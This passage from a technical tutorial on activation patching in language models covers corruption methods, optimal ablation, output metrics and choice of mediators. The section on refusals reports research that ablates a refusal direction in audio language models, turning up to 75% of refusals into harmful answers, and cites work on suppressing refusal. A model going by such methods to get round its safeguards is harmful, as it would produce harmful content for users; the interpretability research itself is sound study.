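Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, but they do not claim that the noise peak is an artifact. Part of the gap could also arise because the two methods remove different information. After the Eiffel Tower is swapped for Kinkakuji Temple, the input still indicates that the subject is a landmark. Noise hides that too, so an MLP that supplies this information would show an effect only in the noise experiment.

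Noise does not always produce a higher peak effect than token swaps. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token swaps concentrated the effect in a few MLP layers up to four times more sharply than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

In the IOI experiment described earlier, with 500 prompts in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". In a separate experiment, they left that token alone and corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", using either noise or two unrelated names. These are the heads they flagged with the logit difference as the metric:

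| Corrupted tokens | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Token swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and first "John" | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

With this metric, which tokens are corrupted matters far more than whether noise or a swap corrupts them. When the second "John" is corrupted, noise finds the same heads as a swap plus one more, the duplicate token head 3.0. Both methods miss the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Corrupting the first two names instead finds all three name movers but misses every S-inhibition head. Noise and swaps disagree more under the paper's two other metrics.

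Neither experiment alone would have revealed both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, because the two types of head supply different information. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. If the corrupted prompt still contains the correct answer, "Mary", restoring the S-inhibition heads' output brings that answer back. If an unrelated name has replaced "Mary", the name movers can attend to the right position but copy the wrong name. Only restoring a head whose output contains "Mary" itself, such as a name mover, can then bring the answer back.

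The methods differed more on the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda's token swap replaced 45 with 01 and flagged five heads, four of which earlier circuit studies had also found. Adding noise to the same token flagged eight heads, including only three of those five. Noise also produced a messier list in a small model that completes Python documentation, though heads 3.0 and 3.6 had the strongest effects under both methods.

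### Too much noise and too little

Noise can give a model inputs unlike any it met in training. A rough calculation shows how unlike. Let σ be the standard deviation of one coordinate of the token embeddings, and d the number of coordinates. A typical embedding lies about σ√d from the average embedding. Noise with standard deviation kσ adds a vector of length kσ√d in a random direction, so the noised embedding lies about

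√(1 + k²) · σ√d

from the average. For the usual k = 3, this is 3.2 times as far out as an ordinary token. The model normalises its states before each layer, which shortens the vector but does not correct its direction.

The same calculation shows why weak noise fails. After subtracting the average embedding from both, the cosine similarity between the noised and original embeddings is about 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 1 it is 0.71, so the vector still points largely towards the original token and the model can often still recover the name. With k = 3 it falls to 0.32, but it never reaches zero, so adding noise never fully removes the original embedding.

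The right amount of noise depends on the model and the type of noise. Meng and colleagues adjusted the noise for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX to match the size of their embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, they also tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, whose standard deviation is only about 1.7σ, and noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Both had a smaller total effect than their standard noise, but it was large enough for causal tracing.

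Zhang and Nanda examined attention in the IOI circuit for signs that noise disrupts it. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averages 0.58. Swapping a token reverses the two names' roles but otherwise leaves the pattern unchanged. Adding noise to the second "John" splits the attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

This split alone does not show that anything has broken. If the model cannot access the second "John", it cannot determine which name occurs twice, so even an intact mechanism might divide its attention.

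In a second, more telling test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the logit difference rose to 1.04 in the token-swap run but only to 0.49 in the noise run. The restored heads supplied the same clean signal in both cases, so the noise must still have affected the result through other paths in the network.

Zhang and Nanda also found that, with noise, head 0.10 appeared harmful on two of their metrics, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name. The head is in the first layer, so it takes the noised embedding directly as input, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. They call all this evidence tentative, and recommend noise only where prompts cannot be aligned or no similar token exists.

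### Replacing an activation without a second prompt

Some experiments leave the input clean and replace a component's activation to measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The replacement is usually zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on another randomly chosen prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's activation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information the replacement carries instead. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the other activations and produce states that never occurred in training. A measure of the component's importance should count only deletion.

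Their solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, a model M and a loss L that compares the altered predictions with the original ones, they choose

a\* = arg min over a of E[ L( M(X with A set to a), M(X) ) ]

The expected loss is an average over the task's prompts X. Starting from the component's mean, gradient descent improves the constant. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement draws one of many constants, so its expected loss is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than that of the best one. Zero, mean, random and optimised values all delete everything the component conveyed about the particular input, so any damage beyond that of the optimised constant must be spoofing.

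Li and Janson compared replacement activations on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their benchmark was the activation from the same sentence with random names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with the benchmark | Optimised constant's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimised constant | 0.907 | 100% |
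| Same sentence with random names (benchmark) | 1 | 88.9% |

By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from setting a typical component to zero is spoofing. Zero is still useful when a head adds the same vector on every IOI prompt, because it removes that contribution, whereas replacing the output with the mean or the optimised constant changes nothing. The mean takes little compute but may be a vector that no prompt produces. A value from a random prompt is realistic by itself, but it carries specific and usually wrong information. The optimised constant must be trained separately for each component and task.

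Recent work mostly avoids using zero as a replacement value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, classes zero as out of distribution by construction. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that recover formulas from data, rejected both zero and noise, and instead used averages over 1,000 training equations, values from corrupted inputs, and swaps between related tokens.

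An optimised constant can also replace noise in causal tracing. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a constant and tested it on prompts they had not used to optimise it. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% for noise.

Li and Janson trained a constant for each mediator to make its restoration work as well as possible. With these constants, restoring attention at the last token in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest value with noise was 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The training partly explains the higher peak but not the lower values elsewhere, which suggest that noise makes many unimportant layers appear slightly important.

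Patching can combine activations from two ordinary prompts into an unnatural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for patches that replace only some coordinates of a vector. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and an experimenter copies the first coordinate of (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9). The result, (0.9, 0.9), has length 1.27 and lies outside the circle. So although a token swap keeps the corrupted run natural, it doesn't guarantee that the restored run will be.

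### Models that repair the damage

A corrupted prompt is a useful baseline only if it changes the model's behaviour, and models often still perform well on damaged text. To study this ability, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained transformers without MLPs on undamaged arithmetic sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted 10% to 90% of the numbers in new sequences. They never corrupted the last number, and the correct continuation stayed the same.

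The ten-layer model was initially trained only on undamaged sequences. It gave the right continuation 94.9% of the time with 10% of the numbers set to zero, 67.0% with 30% and 22.6% with half. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% at a corruption level of 90%, compared with 40% before, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

Garg and Beck also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They deleted words, replaced words with function words, scrambled the letters within words or inserted irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell as the corruption increased, fastest for deletions and replacements and slowest for irrelevant sentences.

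The researchers traced the recovery by patching clean activations into the corrupted run. In the first layer of the ten-layer arithmetic model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed a similar shift, at a depth that varied by task.

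"Repair" here means only that the answer is still right. An arithmetic sequence is redundant, so a model can work out the step from any undamaged stretch without reconstructing the missing numbers. Either way, a corrupted run that still gives the right answer leaves almost no total effect to divide among components. If this happens on only some prompts, the average mixes prompts that have a substantial effect with prompts that have almost none. The same corruption can also disrupt one model strongly and another only weakly, and its effect on a single model can change with more training, so a noise level or corruption rate from an earlier paper needs to be tested again.

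### A procedure for choosing inputs

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) built careful pairs outside the standard tasks. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments agreed with the code, then made two conflicting versions of each, one by changing the description (for instance, "even" to "odd") and the other by changing the code (for instance, 0 to 1).

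The experiments used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The conflicts reduced the share of correct predictions of a function's output by 39.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the edited tokens in early layers or the final token in late layers recovered almost the whole difference, as it must. The informative result was that restoring a few other tokens around layers 10 and 11 recovered about half of the difference for both kinds of edit.

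The following steps combine their precautions with the advice of the other studies:

1. **Start with a narrow contrast.** Change one property and keep the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by means of a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that combines the two words. Changing only "Nobel" alters the head's output, and changing only "Peace" does not, so the two contrasts show which word the head depends on.
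2. **Match the token lengths.** Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits, discard mismatched pairs by default and offer padding as an alternative. *reward-lens* instead cuts the saved activations to the shared length, which can pair up unrelated words when two answers differ early on. A study of several models needs to check the lengths with each model's own tokeniser.
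3. **Check that the model changes its answer.** Run both prompts before any patching, and look at individual pairs as well as the average. Seth and colleagues test whether the model answers the clean prompts correctly often enough and whether the logit difference gives a usable signal. Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated their analysis without pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differed by less than 0.1 logits.
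4. **Try several corruptions.** Corrupt different tokens and use different replacements, since a component that appears with only one of them may depend on a detail of that contrast. Paraphrases and irrelevant sentences that leave the answer unchanged are useless for finding components in this way, but Seth and colleagues use them afterwards to test whether a circuit still works when the wording changes.
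5. **Confirm with a wide contrast.** Once there is a proposed circuit, choose prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle, such as three unrelated names for IOI. Corrupt all components outside the circuit together, and check that the behaviour remains. Wide contrasts are less suitable for scoring single components, partly because they can increase the interaction between the mediator and the bypass.

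## Choosing the metric

A metric reduces the logits from each run to one number. Two metrics can point to different components even when computed on the same runs.

### Definitions

Write z(v) for the logit of token v, P(v) for its probability, r for the right answer and w for a chosen wrong answer.

| Metric | Formula | Example for the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) = exp z(r) / Σ exp z(v) | Probability of "Mary" |
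| Log probability | log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp z(v) | Log probability of "Mary" |
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) = log P(r) − log P(w) | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| KL divergence from the clean output | Σ P_clean(v) · log [P_clean(v) / P(v)] | Distance between the two whole distributions |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than r | 0 if "Mary" comes first |
| Accuracy | 1 if the rank is 0, otherwise 0 | Whether "Mary" comes first |
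| Internal quantity | Depends on the component | Attention from the last token to "Mary" in head 9.9 |

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. KL divergence and rank fall as the output improves, so their gain is the corrupted value minus the restored one. A single logit is a less principled choice, because adding the same number to every logit changes its value but not the model's predictions.

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. It measures any departure from the clean output, but this includes changes unrelated to the task.

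An internal quantity suits narrower questions, such as which earlier heads direct a name mover's attention. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models combine the pieces of a split word into one concept, uses the cosine similarity between a late hidden state and the state from a successful run. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a similar internal score with KL divergence and finds that both identify nearly the same heads and neurons. That agreement needs checking in each new setting, because an internal state can change without much effect on the output.

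### The normalised effect

Many studies divide the gain by the total effect:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "patched" is the metric in the restored run. A normalised effect of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head raised it from −3.5 to −2.1, which is a normalised effect of 0.2.

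A value below 0 means the restored activation pushed the metric further from its clean value. Negative name movers do this in normal operation, so a negative value isn't necessarily an error. A value above 1 means the restored run pushed the metric past its clean value. This can happen when a patch restores components that help the behaviour while those that hurt it remain corrupted.

A prompt with a very small total effect can also produce either kind of value. The filters described earlier address this problem. Another remedy is to divide the average gain by the average total effect. If one prompt has a gain of 1.4 and a total effect of 7, and another has a gain of 0.3 and a total effect of 0.1, this gives 0.24, whereas averaging the two normalised effects gives 1.6. This remedy fails if positive and negative total effects cancel across prompts.

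Measures labelled "share recovered" can also differ in the quantity they use and the direction in which they are normalised. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies the formula to logit differences, while *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of a probability gap. *reward-lens* normalises in the noising direction, where 1 means that corrupting a component completely removes the model's preference.

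### Why the scale matters

Suppose a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit and leaves all other logits alone. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting point. The change in probability depends heavily on where the model started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log probability | Gain in logit difference |
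|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 |

The last row shows saturation. Once the right answer is nearly certain, its probability and log probability can hardly rise, but the logit difference can keep growing. When the right answer is very unlikely, log probability still reflects changes that barely alter the probability.

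Normalising does not remove the distortion. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the head in the example above would raise the probability of "Mary" from 2.9% to 10.9%, compared with 97.1% in the clean run. Its normalised effect would be 0.08 when measured by probability and 0.2 when measured by logit difference.

Accuracy and rank change only when a threshold is crossed. Suppose five heads each contribute a fifth of what the model needs to choose "Mary". Restoring any one of them alone leaves accuracy at zero, but if the other four are already clean, restoring the fifth makes it appear responsible for the whole effect.

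Heimersheim and Nanda show these differences in a patching sweep over GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Rank jumps around layer 15, when the answer passes the last tokens ranked above it. A modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sharp jump in probability, and log probability then levels off. The layer that seems to matter most could therefore depend on which metric is plotted.

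Logit difference fits the architecture better because the residual stream is a sum. Let d be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John", with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in. Apart from a constant, the logit difference is then

(d · h(0) + Σ d · a(l) + Σ d · m(l)) / s

where s is the scale by which the normalisation divides the final state. Each attention or MLP output adds its own term. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", however confident the model already is.

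Additivity is only approximate for patching, because changing one component can change s, and later components may respond to the change. These deviations arise within the network, whereas using probability as the metric adds another nonlinearity after the network has finished its computation.

Logit difference also controls for anything that affects both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names equally increases the probability of "Mary" but leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. This helps when studying why the model predicts one name over another, but it hides components that lead the model to predict a name at all.

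### Where probability and logit difference disagree

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of metric matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers at each token, then added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the subject's last token divided by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
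|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token swaps, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but almost equally important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the last token ranks above the middle ones by probability but below them by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

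These ratios show that the last subject token stands out in causal tracing partly because the method used probability as its metric. They do not establish which metric gives the true location, since nobody has an independent record of where the model recalls each fact.

For negative components, the case against probability is stronger, because it has a floor at zero. Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment shows how head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, escapes detection:

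1. After the token swap, the original right answer has an average probability of 0.03.
2. Restoring a head can lower this to zero at most, so no head can have an average effect below −0.03.
3. The average effect over all heads is 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The threshold for a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean, is therefore −0.027.
4. Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022 and misses the threshold.

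The head removes roughly three quarters of the remaining probability, but it would have to remove about nine tenths to cross the threshold for importance. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected the head on the same task.

Corrupting the input with noise gave a probability of 0.13 in the corrupted run. This left more room for the probability to fall, and measuring it detected both negative name movers. With three unrelated names, the probability had almost no room to fall and measuring it detected neither, while logit difference still detected both. Strong corruption therefore increases the total effect but makes harmful components harder to detect with probability.

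### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises either when the right answer's logit goes up or when the wrong answer's goes down. In the corrupted run, the model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that disrupts the computation and flattens the predictions can look helpful.

The following invented results show two patches with the same score:

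| Run | P(Mary) | P(John) | All other tokens | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 3% | 70% | 27% | −3.15 |
| Patch A | 15% | 50% | 35% | −1.20 |
| Patch B | 3% | 10% | 87% | −1.20 |

Patch A restores some of the probability of the right answer, "Mary". Patch B has no effect on the probability of "Mary" and shifts most of the probability of "John" to unrelated words. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately. It also helps to check the total probability of both names. Under patch B it falls from 73% to 13%, which suggests that the model may no longer be doing the task.

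A drop in a wrong answer's logit does not always mean that the patch damaged the model, since some components normally suppress alternatives. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) allows for this in multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. It also records whether the right option moves into first place. If a patch lowers one wrong option's logit but leaves the other options and overall prediction quality intact, suppression is a more likely explanation than damage.

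### Refusals, free text and code

All these metrics apply to a single prediction, but a refusal, an essay or a program takes many predictions. Researchers can score an early token as a proxy for the whole behaviour, score a fixed response token by token, or generate complete answers and grade them.

**Scoring the first token.** Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compare openings such as "I" and "Sorry" with openings such as "Sure" and "Here". With R for the set of refusal tokens and C for the set of compliance tokens, their margin is

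G = log Σ(R) exp z(t) − log Σ(C) exp z(t)

This metric is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of refusal openings to the total probability of compliance openings. It keeps most of the advantages of logit difference and takes one forward pass. In Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals examined began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

Even so, changing the margin did not always change the written answer. Foo and Lee ablated a residual-stream direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, rather than patching between two runs.

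| Model | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

One possible reason is that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with larger margins, so a similar drop left them still leaning towards refusal. But the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so adding them gives only a rough estimate of the final margins.

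The right opening also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B but both "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B often begins "As a language model". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log probability of "I can't", a phrase that accounts for about 88% of the refusals in its labelled data. This score is a fairly weak substitute for reading the answer. Given a random refused prompt and a random answered one, it is higher for the refused prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

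Metrics for other behaviours lose different information. *How Do LLMs Cite?* measures the logit of an opening square bracket minus that of a full stop, on prompts where the clean and corrupted runs clearly favour opposite tokens. This measures whether the model begins a citation, but not whether it cites the right document. Monea and colleagues score only the first token of longer factual answers, so their metric can't distinguish two answers that start with the same token.

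**Scoring a fixed response.** Researchers can also feed the model a chosen response and measure its prediction at each position, a procedure called teacher forcing. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use it to study vectors that make a model refuse or comply. Wherever the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens, they take the logit difference between those two tokens, and they average the effects over these positions.

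Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines two versions based on KL divergence. With p for the prompt, t\* for the expected response and P_do for the patched model, the next-token version is

Σ KL( P(t_i given p and t\* before i), P_do(t_i given p and t\* before i) )

where the sum runs over the positions i of the response. The joint version compares the two models' distributions over whole sequences:

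KL( P(t_1 … t_n given p), P_do(t_1 … t_n given p) )

For two tokens, the joint version equals the divergence at the first token plus the divergence at the second, averaged over the first tokens the unpatched model might produce. The number of possible beginnings grows rapidly with length, so long responses require approximation. The next-token version is easy to compute exactly, but it calculates the divergence at each position as if the expected text came before it. If that text already contains "Sure, here is", later predictions may favour compliance even if the patched model would not have written those words.

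**Grading complete answers.** Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. He selected cases where a Qwen3 model passed with a written reasoning trace and failed without one, or the reverse. He copied one component's activations for the prompt from the passing run into the failing one, generated a new answer and ran the checker on it.

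At least one attention or MLP patch restored correct behaviour in 52% of the failures on exact form and 31% of those on planning, such as reaching a word count. In these restored cases, more than three quarters of all such patches worked. Senthil Kumar concludes that the recoverable information is spread through the network. However, some cases may have been so close to the pass mark that almost any disturbance would make them pass. Patching in activations from an unrelated prompt would help to distinguish between these explanations.

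The method also takes a lot of compute. With 40 layers and three types of activation, the 14-billion-parameter model must generate 120 complete answers for each case, and Senthil Kumar left out the 32-billion-parameter model for lack of resources. The patches cover only the processing of the prompt, so they cannot restore anything the model computes later in its reasoning.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) scored code output by the share of lines containing indentation, brackets or programming keywords. They took the five layers that a system prompt changed most and replaced their activations with values from a run without the prompt. In 16 of 17 models, this changed the score more than doing the same to the five least changed layers. But they used only ten queries per model and compared absolute changes. They also did not test whether the code ran, so the result shows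 that those layers affect the form of the output, not that they help the model write working programs.

Grading sampled answers adds random variation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts a reasoning trace after each sentence, generates ten continuations and grades them with an automatic evaluator. The paper resamples text rather than patching activations, but a patching study could score its runs the same way. With ten independent answers graded 0 or 1, an average near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which would hide many single-component effects.

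### Reporting several metrics

Once the runs are complete, calculating another output metric takes almost no extra compute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording many metrics in a table, with one row per patching experiment and one column per metric. When the metrics give conflicting results, they trust logit difference most.

For a one-token task, a sound minimum is the logit difference, the separate log probabilities of the right and wrong answers, and KL divergence from the clean output. Accuracy belongs in the final test of a proposed circuit, which checks whether the model still gets the answer right. For longer behaviours, researchers can rank the components with a token score that is quick to compute, then test the highest-ranked ones on complete answers. They should choose the main metric and any word lists before looking at the effects, as Foo and Lee did with their openings.

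| Disagreement | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the right answer's log probability does not | The patch suppresses the wrong answer or damages the model | Total probability of both answers; KL divergence |
| Log probability rises, but logit difference does not | The component supports both answers | A different wrong answer, such as a word that is not a name |
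| Logit difference changes, but probability hardly moves | Probability is near 0 or 1 | The corrupted run's starting probability; a milder corruption |
| Accuracy jumps, but logit difference changes little | Many prompts were close to the threshold | The spread of logit differences across prompts |
| The first-token score moves, but complete answers do not | The token is a poor proxy, or the change is too small to alter the choice | The score after patching; a larger sample of graded answers |

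## Choosing the mediator

The mediator restored in a run can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single number, and this choice can change where in the network a behaviour seems to be located. There are few large mediators, so testing them is quick, but each mixes many kinds of information. Small mediators can separate these kinds, but there are far more of them to test, and finding some of them requires training another model first.

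The table runs from coarse to fine. The counts are for GPT-2 small and the 14-token IOI sentence used above. The counts for heads and neurons apply when the experimenter restores all tokens together.

| Mediator | What the patch overwrites | What a positive result means | Number to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream state | The running sum at one token after one layer | Useful information is at that token by that depth | 168 |
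| Layer output | What one layer's attention or MLP adds at one token | That layer's contribution matters there | 336 |
| Attention head | The output of one head | What the head moves between tokens matters | 144 |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | That number carries part of the effect | 36,864 |
| Direction or subspace | The part of an activation that lies along chosen vectors | The output responds to that part, though perhaps not in normal runs | Infinitely many |
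| Sparse-autoencoder feature | The strength of one direction from a trained dictionary | As for a direction | Often tens of thousands per layer |
| Path | What one component passes to another | The first component affects the output by way of the second | 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers |

### Criteria for a good mediator

In the 2026 journal version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues compare mediators by four criteria. A mediator should be sparse, so that the explanation uses as little of the network as possible, and general, so that it holds for a wide range of inputs. It should also be selective, so that the explanation covers the behaviour in question and little else, and faithful to what the original model does. These criteria conflict, because treating the whole network as one mediator is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

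The survey describes coarse mediators as tending to be general and easy to search, but neither sparse nor selective. Fine mediators tend to have the opposite strengths. Mediators that require training can be less faithful to the model, because training may produce a concept that the model never had. These judgements come from a reading of the literature rather than a common test, and the survey notes that few studies measure generality or selectivity.

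The choice also depends on the purpose. Whole layers may be enough if the aim is only to find a place to edit the model. To test a specific hypothesis about the model's algorithm, Mueller and colleagues favour subspaces trained to match the hypothesised variables. To explain a behaviour without such a hypothesis, they suggest starting with single directions.

### Single layers and windows of layers

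The residual stream state after layer 15 is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all layers so far at that token. If restoring this state recovers the behaviour, the useful information is present by that depth, but the result doesn't show which layer supplied it. Restoring one MLP output is more specific because it puts back a single term of the sum. One term often has hardly any effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, a method called sliding-window patching.

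Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring a window of layers together has a larger effect than restoring the same layers separately. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL and compared each window's effect with the sum of its single-layer effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak window effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. Across the other combinations of metric, corruption and window size, the window's advantage was typically at least 20%. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

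Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes. First, if only layer 15's MLP output is clean, the MLP in layer 16 still computes from a mostly corrupted state, and its output may counteract the restored one. Restoring a window of layers overwrites both outputs. Second, several layers may together carry out a step that none of them can complete alone.

Measuring the effect in probability can produce the same excess even when the layers don't interact. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 1% to 6.9%. If two layers each add 2, restoring both raises the probability from 1% to 35.5%, a gain 2.9 times the sum of the separate gains. The choice of metric probably doesn't explain all of Zhang and Nanda's result, because the excess was also typical when they measured logit difference.

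A high score for a ten-layer window centred on layer 17 means that restoring the clean outputs of roughly layers 12 to 21 together moves the prediction, not that layer 17 itself matters. If only layer 15 had an effect, every window containing it would get the same score, and the heat map would show a plateau ten layers wide. Ten layers that each contribute a little could also produce a broad hump. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single effects are small. Plotting the single-layer and windowed curves together shows how much of the peak depends on the grouping.

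### Gender bias in heads and neurons

Vig and colleagues looked for gender bias in GPT-2 with two kinds of mediator and got two different maps.

For the neurons, they filled 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They then replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. In the earlier "nurse" example, this raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6. The total effect averaged 112.3 over the prompts in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The average was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male.

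A "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of the hidden state at the profession word, not a number inside an MLP. GPT-2 small has 13 × 768 = 9,984 of them, counting the embedding as layer 0.

For the attention heads, they used WinoBias, a set of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which points to the nurse, and the other is "was screaming", which points to the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. The mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

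| | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the prompt | "she" to "he" | "nurse" to "man" |
| Strongest effects | Middle layers | Embedding and first layer |
| Smallest set that matched the effect of all | 10 of 144 | 4%, or about 400 |
| Separate effects added up, compared with the joint effect | Within about 11% in every GPT-2 model | 4.0 compared with 112.3 |

The neuron map has to start at the embedding, because the profession is the only word that changes and restoring its whole embedding is the same as changing the word. All the information about the gender of "man" enters the model there, so strong effects in the embedding are little help in locating where the model computes which pronoun to use. Attention weights can matter only where a head uses the pronoun to pick out one of the occupations, and those heads were mostly in layers 4 and 5. Head 5.10 attends to the stereotypical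 occupation, and head 4.6 attends to the other one. The prompts may also account for part of the contrast between neurons and heads, because Vig and colleagues never tested both on the same sentences.

Vig and colleagues chose the ten heads by repeatedly adding the head that raised the effect most. Many of the remaining heads lower the effect, so these ten can match the total for all 144 even though they are not the only active heads.

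Vig and colleagues interpret the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 as synergy, with neurons amplifying each other's effects, but their measure may account for much of the gap. A total effect of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, which adds 4.7 to its logarithm. If thousands of neurons each contributed a tiny, independent share of that 4.7, each neuron's proportional effect would nearly equal its share. The separate effects would then add up to about 4.7, although restoring all the neurons together would still give 112.3. This estimate is rough because it treats an average over prompts as one prompt and ignores the influence of early neurons on later ones. Vig and colleagues also report that their results were robust to the choice of metric. The heads could not show such a gap because the total effect on Winobias was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and adding and multiplying changes that small give nearly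 the same result.

The sharp drop in neuron effects after the embedding was missing in five models outside the GPT-2 family, and in one of them, Transformer-XL, the effects rose through the first third of the layers. Attention effects were still concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, but in BERT-large this depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several words.

### Directions and sparse-autoencoder features

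A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as animal names and one-digit numbers. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by assigning each concept a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. A patch can then target the direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_corrupted + [v · (h_clean − h_corrupted)] v

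The expression in brackets measures how far apart the clean and corrupted activations are along v. A subspace patch does the same for several orthogonal vectors.

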